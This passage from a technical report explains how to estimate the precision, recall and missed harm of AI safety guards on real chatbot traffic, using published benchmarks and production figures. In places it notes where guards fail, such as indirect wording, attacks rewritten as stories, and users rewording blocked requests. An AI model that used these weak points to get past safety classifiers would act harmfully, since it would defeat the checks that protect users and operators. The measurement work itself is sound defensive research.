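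Different definitions of harm could account for much of that gap. ToxicChat labels toxic language as well as jailbreaks, but the Ministral was told to judge only whether a prompt requested harmful content. It could have followed its instructions and still disagreed with the labels. The prompts are also more than three years old and come from visitors to a single demonstration.

Published scores for dedicated guards are even harder to compare. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its smaller model has an F1 of 100 on the handwritten SimpleSafetyTests and 83.5 on ToxicChat, its lowest score on the seven benchmarks. Only the ToxicChat score reflects false positives, so the difference between the two scores doesn't show how much recall changed. The developers could show the change by publishing the model's recall on ToxicChat's harmful prompts.

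Harmful prompts collected from real traffic may not represent all the harmful requests in it if a classifier selected them. In *WildChat* (2024), a classifier called Detoxify flagged 8.12% of users' messages as toxic, OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 6.05%, and both flagged 3.73%. If a tester had used Detoxify to collect the toxic messages, Detoxify's apparent recall would be 100% and Moderation's would be 46%. Collecting them with Moderation instead would give Moderation 100% and Detoxify 62%.

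Failures reported from production have the opposite bias. The customers in Ming and colleagues' account report harmful requests because the guard let them through, so its recall on those requests would start at zero however well it handled other requests. A test set drawn from production can also have an artificial mix. The moderation set in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) is based on a real guard's workload, but its developers chose 934 risky and 566 benign examples and added adversarial versions of some risky ones. They state that the proportions don't represent natural traffic.

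To find out whether a stress set overstates or understates a guard's recall in deployment, a tester would need harmful requests from the deployment that were selected without using that guard. People would label each request by type, and the tester would compare the guard's recall on each type with its recall on the matching stress-set prompts, at the same threshold. If recall matched within every type but differed overall, the stress set would have the wrong mix of types, and reweighting would correct it. Lower recall on the real requests within a type would mean that the stress-set prompts of that type are too easy, and higher recall would mean that they are too hard. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70% recall on a type would require about 290 independent prompts of that type from each source.

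A smaller study could estimate only the share of harmful requests at each level of explicitness, by having people rate harmful prompts from public chat logs on Karne's scale. The estimate for indirect requests would be the most reliable, because Karne's annotators recognised indirect wording most consistently. That share also matters most for Llama Guard 3, whose recall differs by 62 points between indirect and direct wording and by 17 between direct and blunt.

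## Calculating precision and missed harm for mixed traffic

An operator who has estimates of recall, the false-positive rate and prevalence for the same traffic can calculate how many flags will be wrong and how many harmful requests will get through each day.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in computer security. Its example is a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion and flagged one in 100,000 harmless records would have a precision of about 66%. If its recall fell to 70%, precision would still be about 58%. But if it caught every intrusion and flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, precision would be about 2%.

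The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive result means. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), which measures the problem in a dataset built by an automatic detector, cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel on the fallacy. Axelsson also considered how staff would react to false alarms. Studies of plant operators suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false, though nobody had tested this in computer security.

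### Choosing the population and the unit

The population might be every prompt sent to one product in a month. The operator must also decide whether to count prompts, conversations or users, and use the same unit and the same definition of harm for recall, the false-positive rate and prevalence.

Prevalence can change greatly depending on whether prompts or prompt–response pairs are labeled. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, 53% of the 6,000 prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.7% of the prompt–response pairs were harmful. Given only the prompts, WildGuard caught 84% of the harmful pairs in the test data. Its precision was 6%, largely because most of the malicious prompts received safe responses.

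False-positive rates also depend on whether they are measured per prompt, per conversation, or per user. If a guard independently flags 1% of benign prompts, it will flag at least one prompt in 9.6% of benign ten-prompt conversations. A user who sends 300 benign prompts a month has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. These percentages are probably too high, because real false alarms tend to cluster on users who keep asking about the same subject. But an operator who suspends accounts after a single flag still needs the rate per user.

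*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, combines recall measured over patterns of defects with a flag rate measured over turns of conversation. Because these units don't match, the paper describes the resulting correction as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

### The calculation

1. Take recall (R) from harmful prompts like those the deployment receives, reweighted by type if necessary, at the threshold the guard will use.
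2. Take the false-positive rate (F) from benign requests in the same traffic, at the same threshold. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which discusses defences against AI-assisted scams, likewise advises estimating this rate from the deployment's own benign traffic or adjusting it to match.
3. Choose a low, a middle and a high value for prevalence (π).
4. For N requests a day, calculate the harmful requests flagged (πRN), the harmful requests missed (π(1 − R)N), the false alarms ((1 − π)FN) and precision.
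5. Repeat step 4 using the ends of the confidence intervals for R and F.

The precision formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × R / F

At 1% prevalence, R must be 99 times F for half of the flags to be correct. A guard with 90% recall could then flag at most 0.91% of benign requests. At 0.1% prevalence, the limit would be 0.09%.

The ratio R / F also determines which guard has the higher precision, whatever the prevalence. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect fabricated citations, makes this point about its own results. At 2% prevalence, GPT-5.1 had 4.0% precision, which implies that its recall was about twice its false-positive rate. An operator who doesn't know the prevalence can therefore rank guards by precision, as long as R and F were measured on suitable prompts. This ranking shouldn't be the only criterion, because a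 guard that catches almost no harmful prompts can still have a high ratio.

### A worked example from message screening

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, audited Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and four other harms. The test set has 2,332 synthetic cases, 1,179 of them harmful. Most of the harmless cases share the topic and vocabulary of the harmful ones.

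One of the service's detectors is designed to detect scams that persuade people to send a payment. It flagged 84.9% of the harmful English cases and none of the harmless ones, so its precision on the test set was 100%. But the reported figures imply there were only 115 harmless cases. The 95% Wilson intervals are 77.4% to 90.2% for recall and 0% to 3.2% for the false-positive rate.

To find out how low precision could be at 1% prevalence, Tuzhykov combined the lower end for recall with the upper end for false positives:

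(0.01 × 0.774) / (0.01 × 0.774 + 0.99 × 0.032) ≈ 19.6%

The unrounded interval ends give 19.5%, the figure Tuzhykov reports. The table shows the same calculation for a platform with 100,000 messages a day.

| Prevalence | Harmful messages a day | Missed a day (95% interval) | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 15 (10–23) | 0 to 3,230 | at least 2.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 151 (98–226) | 0 to 3,200 | at least 19.5% |
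| 5% | 5,000 | 756 (490–1,130) | 0 to 3,070 | at least 55.7% |

The number of missed harmful messages rises in proportion to prevalence, while the number of false alarms hardly changes. The precision bound is cautious because it combines the worst values from both rates' intervals.

Nearly all the uncertainty about precision comes from the small number of harmless cases. With recall at its measured 84.9% and the false-positive rate still at 3.2%, precision at 1% prevalence would rise only to 21%. If the detector had flagged none of 1,000 harmless cases, the lower bound on precision would be 67%. If it had flagged none of 10,000, the bound would be 95%.

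A single verdict can change estimated precision a lot in a set this small. The romance-scam detector also flagged no harmless English cases in the main run, but it flagged one of 118 in a repeat run. At 1% prevalence, that one false positive lowers its estimated precision from 100% to about 50%. Across the whole test, 3.2% of cases received a different decision in at least one of three runs.

The harmless cases are also unusually difficult. Across all languages, the service flagged 5.8% of the harmless cases made by minimally editing a harmful one, but none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages. Tuzhykov therefore expects precision to be higher than these figures on ordinary traffic, but lower on platforms where most messages are about money, dating or games.

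Recall varied with who was speaking and which language model wrote the test case. These figures pool all six detectors.

| Harmful cases | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Written as the perpetrator | 95.1% | 93.4–96.4% |
| Written as a victim, harm still happening | 89.9% | 85.6–93.0% |
| Written as a third party reporting harm | 63.6% | 54.1–72.1% |
| Generated by Claude | 93.6% | 91.4–95.3% |
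| Generated by Gemini | 89.5% | 86.7–91.8% |
| Generated by Qwen (held out) | 67.9% | 49.3–82.1% |

The number of missed messages would depend heavily on the mix of speakers. With the test set's mix, the service would miss about 89 of every 1,000 harmful messages. If half came from perpetrators and half from third parties, it would miss about 207. Tuzhykov sent the third-party reports without the settings the service offers for them, so some of these misses may be avoidable.

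The Qwen result suggests that recall on the main test set may overstate recall on other writing, but it comes from only 28 harmful cases. All 28 are in English, where the service's overall recall (88.6%) was lower than in the other languages, so language may explain a little of the gap. The service also flagged two of the 26 harmless Qwen cases. The recall and false-positive rate on the Qwen cases would give a precision of about 8% at 1% prevalence, but this figure is very uncertain because the samples are so small.

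The vendor, Tuteliq AB, engaged ImproveIT Solutions to commission and fund the study. Tuzhykov states that the vendor could correct factual errors but had no editorial control. A language model checked every label, but only one person reviewed them. The service screens messages between people, not prompts to a chatbot, so these rates can't be used for a prompt guard, although the calculation is the same.

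### Published figures for prevalence

Few sources measure how many real chatbot requests are harmful. The closest are *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and three larger collections of conversations, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), *WildChat* and *ShareChat* (2025). Anthropic has also reported how its own classifiers behaved on real traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and a follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

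| Source | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Users' opening messages labelled toxic | 7.1% |
| WildChat | User messages flagged by OpenAI's Moderation tool | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations with at least one message flagged by the same tool | 5% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | User messages flagged by the same tool, in a sample of 1,000 examples | 3.08% |
| ShareChat | User messages flagged as toxic | 2.9% |
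| Constitutional Classifiers | Increase in refusals on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Production traffic flagged | 0.05% |

Only the ToxicChat figure, 7.3% in the version that Alderete and colleagues used, is a labelled prevalence. The messages are a random sample, but from a single chatbot demonstration, and more than 99% are in English. People labelled only some of them, because an automatic tool screened out messages with very low toxicity scores and these were counted as non-toxic. In a trial, this screening missed one of 48 toxic messages. The definition of "toxic" is a more serious limitation, because an operator who wants to block only help with weapons and cyberattacks would probably have a much lower prevalence.

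The figures from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat are flag rates, so they include false alarms and leave out any harm the tool missed. They also reflect who used the service and for what. WildChat offered free access without an account, and of the user messages the Moderation tool flagged there, 88.5% were flagged as sexual. The two LMSYS-Chat-1M figures differ partly because one counts conversations and the other counts messages. The paper introducing LMSYS-Chat-1M warns that the tool's recall may be low, so the true share of harmful conversations could be higher.

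The two Anthropic figures are lower partly because its classifiers cover a much narrower kind of harm. The 0.05% comes from classifiers that detect content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran them on live traffic without acting on the results. The 0.38-point increase corresponds to about 19 conversations, so given sampling error alone, the true increase could be roughly 0.24 to 0.59 points. Anthropic treats both figures as measures of unwanted refusals, but the traffic was not labeled, so they could also include correct flags.

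An operator without a better estimate of prevalence could calculate results for harmful-prompt rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. For a guard with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, precision would be 8%, 48% and 83%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting a range like this and separating parts of the service where prevalence differs. It also suggests checking only at important decision points, such as large payments, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic.

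### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

An operator can narrow this range with the share of all requests that the guard flags, q, which needs no labels. Some flags are correct and the rest are false alarms, so

q = πR + (1 − π)F

This can be rewritten as q = F + π(R − F). Solving for π gives

π = (q − F) / (R − F)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, published in 1978 and still used in epidemiology. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), for instance, applies it to the results of an imperfect test to estimate how many people have antibodies.

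Suppose a guard flags 1.5% of 100,000 requests a day and has 90% recall. The table shows how much precision and missed harm depend on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Precision | Harmful requests missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.67% | 100% | 167 |
| 0.5% | 1.12% | 67% | 112 |
| 1.0% | 0.56% | 34% | 56 |
| 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If F is unknown, the flag rate gives only upper limits on prevalence and F. Prevalence is at most q / R, or 1.67% here, and F is at most q / (1 − π), because false alarms can't outnumber flags. So if classifiers flag 0.05% of traffic and harmful requests are rare, we know even without labels that they can't be flagging much more than 0.05% of benign requests, though their precision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

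The limit on prevalence is only as reliable as the recall figure. Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's Moderation tool caught only 11.7% of ToxicChat's toxic messages. If its recall were the same on WildChat, where it flagged 6.05% of user messages, up to 52% of those messages could be toxic, which is hard to believe. The tool may be better at catching the sexual content that dominates WildChat's flags, or OpenAI may have changed it between the two studies. Either would mean that the ToxicChat recall doesn't apply to WildChat.

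The raw flag rate overestimates prevalence when prevalence is below F / (F + 1 − R), which is 9.1% for a guard with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Above that point, misses outnumber false alarms and the flag rate underestimates prevalence. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a scanner for vulnerable add-ons to AI agents had a recall of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%, so the two errors would balance at a prevalence of about 25%. The scanner flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and the correction raised this only to 26.5%. For a guard on ordinary traffic, where harm is much rarer, the correction will usually lower the estimate substantially.

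The formula gives a negative prevalence if the flag rate is below the false-positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the method to count similar comments in peer reviews, sets negative estimates to zero. Such a zero doesn't show that harm is absent. In *Catching One in Five*, the automated check flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the formula could not recover any of them. For a guard, a negative estimate may also mean that the operator measured F on benign prompts that are harder than the real traffic.

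### Carrying the uncertainty through

The estimate inherits sampling error from q, R and F. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance for the same estimator, which they use to correct scores from language models that grade answers. Written for a guard, it is

variance of π ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)²F(1 − F)/b + π²R(1 − R)/h] / (R − F)²

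Here n is the number of requests used to measure the flag rate, b is the number of benign prompts used to measure F, and h is the number of harmful prompts used to measure R.

In the example with a 1% false-positive rate, if n is 100,000, b is 2,000 and h is 300, the estimated prevalence is 0.56%, with a 95% interval of 0.07% to 1.06%. With recall held at 90%, precision could then be anywhere from 4% to 63%. About 97% of the variance in the prevalence estimate comes from F. Raising b to 10,000 would narrow the prevalence interval to 0.33% to 0.80% and the precision interval to 20% to 48%. Tripling h would have almost no effect.

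Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the labelled examples between the two classes according to how much uncertainty each contributes. In this example, the formula gives about 59 benign prompts for every harmful one. That split would be poor for estimating missed harm, because the number missed depends directly on 1 − R. With recall measured on only 300 harmful prompts, the guard could be missing between 40 and 78 harmful requests a day, even if prevalence were exactly 0.56%.

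Simulation can combine all these errors without a formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* repeated its calculation 10,000 times. Each time, it resampled the reviewed papers, drew new values for the classifier's two error rates from binomial distributions, and recalculated prevalence. It used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. An operator can calculate intervals for precision and missed harm in the same way.

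If the guard flagged none of the benign prompts, every binomial draw will give a false-positive rate of zero, and the simulated precision will be 100% with no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues avoid this in their formula by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class before calculating the interval. An operator should also resample whole users instead of single requests, because one person may send the same prompt many times. In WildChat, the most common jailbreak prompt appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

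### Label shift and its main assumption

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is a special case of a broader method in machine learning. Label shift means that the proportions of the classes change between the test data and deployment, while the examples within each class stay the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate the new proportions from a classifier's verdicts. Their method uses a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the classifier gives each verdict to each true class. For a guard with two verdicts, it is

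| | Harmful request | Benign request |
|---|---|---|
| Guard flags | R | F |
| Guard passes | 1 − R | 1 − F |

Multiplying this matrix by the true proportions, π and 1 − π, gives the expected shares of flagged and passed requests. Reversing the calculation recovers the proportions from the observed shares. With two classes, the result is the Rogan–Gladen formula. The method works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, as long as R and F differ so that the matrix can be inverted.

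The new proportions can also be used to correct the guard's scores. If a score of 0.90 is an accurate probability on a balanced test set, the odds of harm are 9 to 1. At 1% prevalence, multiplying those odds by 1/99 gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%.

Correcting the scores requires each class to have the same score distribution in testing and deployment. The prevalence estimate requires only that R and F stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that their estimator remains unbiased under some differences between the calibration and test data, but this result doesn't cover changes in R or F. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models by default, without justification. An operator should be equally careful about reusing rates from another product or an earlier version of a guard.

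Suppose the guard in the example starts flagging 2.5% of requests instead of 1.5%. If F is still 1%, estimated prevalence triples from 0.56% to 1.69%, which suggests many more attacks, but if a new group of customers has raised F to 2%, prevalence is still about 0.57%. F could realistically change this much, since the false-positive rates in Karne's experiment at least doubled between WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

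The flag rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, because any flag rate between F and R is consistent with some prevalence π. A partial check is possible if the guard has a middle verdict, such as "controversial". Suppose that in testing, a guard labelled 60% of harmful prompts "unsafe" and another 30% "controversial", compared with 0.2% and 0.8% of benign prompts. If it then labels 0.5% of live requests "unsafe" and 1.0% "controversial", the estimated prevalence is 0.50% from the "unsafe" verdicts alone and 0.56% from both verdicts together, so the estimates roughly agree. If the "controversial" share were 2.0% instead, the estimates would be 0.50% and 1.69%, and at least one of the rates measured in testing would no longer apply. Agreement is weaker evidence that the rates still apply, because changes in the harmful and benign requests can offset each other.

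## Checking the estimate by labelling samples of real traffic

An operator can check a calculated precision or miss rate by having people label some of the live traffic. A random sample of flagged requests gives precision, and a random sample of unflagged requests shows how many harmful ones got through. The unflagged sample has to be far larger, because harmful requests are very rare in it.

Suppose a guard receives 1,000,000 requests in a month, of which 0.5% are harmful, and has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

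| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,500 | 500 |
| Benign | 9,950 | 985,050 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 |

The guard's precision is 31%, and labelling 1,000 flagged requests would give an interval of about 28% to 34%. Labelling 10,000 unflagged requests would find only about five harmful ones, each representing about 99 in the unflagged traffic. The exact 95% interval for a count of five rare events is 1.6 to 11.7, so the guard could have missed between 160 and 1,150 harmful requests. Its recall could therefore be between about 80% and 97%, even if the 4,500 catches were known exactly. Narrowing that range to two percentage points either way would require labelling roughly 150,000 unflagged requests.

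### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Harmful requests that a guard misses often score just below its threshold, so an operator can label a larger share of the requests there. Each harmful request found must then count for the number of requests it represents:

estimated misses = Σ 1/pᵢ

The sum covers the harmful requests found in the sample, and pᵢ is the probability that request i was selected. This is called inverse-probability weighting. In the example below, 350 of the 500 misses are among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests.

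| Group of unflagged requests | Total | Labelled | Weight | Harmful found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 35 | 350 |
| All others | 965,550 | 8,000 | 121 | 1 | 121 |

The estimate is 471 misses, which gives a recall of 90.5%. Without the weights, the estimate from 36 harmful requests in 10,000 would be about 3,550 misses and a recall of 56%.

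The method works only if every unflagged request has a known, nonzero chance of being selected, so the operator should record that chance when drawing the sample. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production system for checking content quality that uses logged probabilities in this way to estimate misses among the items it passes automatically. The system also caps extreme weights, which makes the estimate more stable but can bias it. In the example, a cap of 50 would reduce the estimate to 400 misses and make the guard look better.

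The largest uncertainty comes from the single miss far below the threshold. The interval for a count of one is 0.03 to 5.6, or 3 to 670 requests after weighting. Even if the other group had exactly 350 misses, recall could be from 81% to 93%. The design has ruled out very high recall but barely changed the lower limit.

Real misses may also be further from the threshold than this example assumes. Loosening Qwen3Guard's threshold to flag 10% of WildChat instead of 1% reduced its miss rate on Karne's held-out indirect requests only from 76% to 32%. A band covering that additional 9% of ordinary traffic would therefore contain only a little over half of the requests missed at the 1% threshold.

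### Using a second detector

A second detector can find possible misses whatever score the first guard gave them. Suppose it flags 60% of harmful requests and 1% of benign ones. It would then flag about 10,150 of the requests that the first guard passed. People labelling all of these would find 300 misses, instead of the five from a random sample of similar size.

The operator can then estimate how many misses both detectors overlooked. Suppose the second detector also flags 60% of the first guard's confirmed catches and is equally good at finding the first guard's misses. The 300 misses it found would then be 60% of the total, which gives 300 / 0.6 = 500 misses, including 200 that both detectors overlooked. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

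This calculation assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. If the second detector found only 30% of the misses, people would confirm 150 of them, the estimated number of misses would fall to 250, and estimated recall would rise from 90% to about 95%. Overestimates like this are likely, because *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found that 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

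The confirmed misses still give a minimum for the total number of misses, as long as the labels are right. To estimate the rest, the operator could also label a random sample of requests that neither detector flagged. User reports and account histories may also help, because they don't depend on the wording of a single prompt.

### Correcting machine labels with human ones

A language model acting as a judge could label all 985,550 unflagged requests, but even a small error rate would greatly inflate the estimated number of misses. If the model wrongly marks 0.1% of benign requests as harmful, it adds about ten false misses to the five real ones in a sample of 10,000. The estimate for all unflagged requests then triples to about 1,480 misses, and apparent recall falls to 75%. The same error rate would hardly affect precision, because it would add only about ten false catches to the 4,500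 real ones.

Prediction-powered inference corrects a large set of machine labels with a small set of human ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general estimator:

estimated rate = λ × (mean machine label on the large set) + mean of (human label − λ × machine label) on the small set

Labels are 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. λ sets how much the estimate relies on the machine. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. If λ is 1, the estimate is the machine's rate minus its average error, which is the version in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

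Suppose the judge correctly marks 80% of the misses as harmful and wrongly marks 0.1% of benign requests. It then marks 1,385 unflagged requests as harmful, of which 400 are misses and 985 are benign. People label a random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests and find five harmful ones, while the judge marks 14 in the same sample. The judge therefore overcounts by nine in 10,000, which scales to 887 across all unflagged requests. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 1,385 − 887 = 498 misses.

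The estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, as long as the human labels are correct and the small set is a random sample of the same traffic. But it can be imprecise. Here the judge and the human labellers disagree on 11 requests in 10,000, more than twice the number of real misses, so the correction is noisier than a count of the human labels alone.

The table compares the designs when the true number of misses is 500. Each design uses 10,000 human labels on unflagged requests, and the judge labels all unflagged traffic.

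| Design | Standard error of the estimated misses |
|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels only | 220 |
| Heavier sampling near the threshold, as above | 145 |
| Judge with 0.1% false marks, λ = 1 | 325 |
| Same judge, λ = 0.29 (the best value) | 195 |
| Judge with 0.01% false marks, λ = 1 | 140 |
| Judge with 0.1% false marks; people label everything it marks and a random sample of the rest | 105 |

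Prediction-powered inference helps little unless the judge's false marks are rare compared with the misses. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many human labels are needed. These reduce to the ordinary formulas when the machine labels carry no information.

The last design does best because people mostly label the requests most likely to be harmful, and inverse-probability weighting corrects for the uneven sampling. However, they would probably find only about one miss among the requests that the judge passed. If they found one, recall could still be as low as 81%.

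### Label errors, disagreement and policy

A human annotator who wrongly marks one in 1,000 benign requests as harmful would distort the estimate as much as the judge does. A second reviewer can quickly recheck all 15 apparent misses, which should remove most of the false ones. Rechecking won't find harmful requests that the first annotator overlooked, but the operator can measure how often this happens by hiding known harmful prompts in the sample.

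Asking a judge the same question several times is less useful, because it may repeat the same mistake. In simulations in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), majority votes over repeated judgments gave biased prevalence estimates in every setting. Prediction-powered inference had a bias of at most one percentage point, which is good for a common outcome. But one point is about 20 times the miss rate in the example, so these simulations don't show that the method is accurate enough for rare misses.

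Some disagreements are about judgment rather than error. Two annotators in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* labelled the same 1,050 prompt–response pairs. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, although they agreed on 93% of the pairs. A guard's measured precision could vary by a similar factor depending on who labels its flags. (Harmful pairs were about four times as common in this sample as in the full dataset, so annotators would probably disagree less often on ordinary traffic.)

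Annotators will probably disagree more often about requests near the threshold. *Agent Skills in the Wild* reviewed 50 add-ons that its scanner had scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Of these, 22 had real vulnerabilities, 19 didn't, and experts disagreed on the other nine. Sampling more heavily near the threshold finds more misses, but it makes the result depend more on how annotators resolve difficult cases.

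A written policy helps, but it may not settle what counts as a false positive. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Its classifiers are meant to block the first two, but they also block many low-risk requests as a safety margin. Suppose that of 1,000 blocked requests, 100 are prohibited, 200 are high-risk, 500 are low-risk and 200 are benign. Precision is 30% if only the first two categories count as correct blocks, and 80% if low-risk requests count as well.

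Annotators should record a category for each request instead of just "harmful" or "benign". If the policy changes, the operator can then recalculate the results using the same labels and weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for model outputs, that one weighted sample gives unbiased estimates under several definitions of harm. The estimates may still be very noisy if the sample has few examples of what the new definition adds.

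### What developers have published

Anthropic and Google have both published figures from real traffic, but neither company's paper reports precision or recall on that traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues measured Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate by running the system silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A probe checked every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The exchanges that the probe escalated but the system didn't flag are an obvious group to sample heavily for misses, but the paper reports no such audit.

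The paper compares the newer system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the older figure is an increase in refusals per conversation and the newer one is a share of queries. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older system on production traffic, it refused 0.073%. The newer system flagged about a third less than that. The stronger evidence of progress is that it uses less computation and resists attack. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break it. This result isn't an estimate of recall on live traffic, because the testers were trying to defeat the system.

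In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as a miss. Earlier in the project a false alarm had counted fifty times as much, but they changed this because the probes missed too many attacks. The table shows both results for the probe they selected.

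| Result | Final weights | Earlier weights (less on misses) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Benign cybersecurity prompts flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 69.6% |

The ordinary prompts were 33,132 short coding prompts, including real user traffic with personal details removed. The researchers treated them all as benign. If 0.1% were attacks and the probe caught most of them, about 30 of its roughly 230 "false positives" would have been real attacks. The result for benign cybersecurity prompts is less certain, because the reported percentages suggest that set had only about 150 prompts.

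The paper says its findings informed probes now running in Gemini, but it doesn't give those probes' flag rate or threshold. The threshold matters because, in the table, the lower false-positive rates came with almost twice as many missed short attacks.

Companies publish even less about some newer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announces a retrained classifier that blocks one reported attack technique in over 99% of cases. It warns that the classifier also flags more benign coding requests, but doesn't give a figure for the increase. Tech Jack Solutions, citing secondary sources, reports that the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, and notes that this figure doesn't include a false-positive rate.

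### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can measure false positives on prompts they choose. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals by its safeguards counted as failures. This implies that the safeguards blocked about four in ten of these harmless questions. The result can help scientists choose a model, but such questions are a tiny part of ordinary traffic.

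A business customer can log the refusals on its own requests and label a sample of them, along with some requests that went through. But nobody outside the developer can draw a random sample of all users' requests, see the scores near the threshold or check the developer's labels. An independent auditor would need access to all three to verify a claim about recall in production.

Privacy also limits what developers can check. Contracts or privacy laws may prevent staff from reading some customers' prompts, and removing names and addresses can take away context an annotator needs. If only some users allow review, their requests may differ from everyone else's. Letting a model read the private prompts and report only totals would protect users better, but people would still need to label some of those prompts to correct for the model's errors.

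Public chat logs are the easiest substitute because anyone can label them and repeat the test. They are useful for setting a provisional threshold, though they can be wrong in either direction. Karne's WildChat thresholds flagged at least twice the intended share of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Three of Anthropic's earlier systems, with thresholds set to 0.1% on WildChat, refused only 0.036% to 0.073% of production queries. (For one of them, which had two stages, the threshold was set on the second stage alone.)

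### Silent trials and drift

A silent trial runs the guard on live traffic without letting it block anything. The operator can measure the flag rate, label samples and correct the threshold before the guard starts blocking requests. The main model still answers flagged requests during the trial, so the operator can see which ones lead to harmful answers. This is no longer possible once blocking begins, because the model stops answering those requests. Harmful answers can reach users during the trial, so an operator replacing an existing guard should keep the old one active.

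A trial also tests the whole system rather than just the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could let attacks through, and a test that sends prompts directly to the classifier could miss these bugs.

Users can react to blocking only after it begins. Suppose everyone behind the 4,500 blocked harmful requests rewords their request and tries once more, and the guard catches half of these second attempts. It has now caught 6,750 of 9,500 harmful requests, so recall falls from 90% to 71%, although neither the guard nor the users' aims have changed. Benign users may also reword their requests or leave, which changes the false-positive rate.

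The operator therefore needs to keep labelling a small random sample of unflagged requests after launch, alongside any heavier sampling. From blocked requests alone, the operator can't tell what the guard has started to miss, and retraining on them would mostly train it on requests it already catches.

With small samples, you can detect only large changes. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which adapts safety classifiers as attacks and policies change, recall measured from blocks of 300 labels had a standard error of three to seven points. Recall would need to differ by about 8 to 19 points between two such blocks before the difference was clearly more than chance.

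Checking results every week also increases the risk of mistaking chance variation for drift. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes intervals that remain valid however often the results are checked. In a test on news headlines, 55% of which were misinformation, the method used labels from three language models and needed 616 human labels to produce an interval ten percentage points wide. The next-best method needed 742. An interval that wide could reveal a large change in a guard's precision, but it is too wide to track a miss rate of 0.05%.
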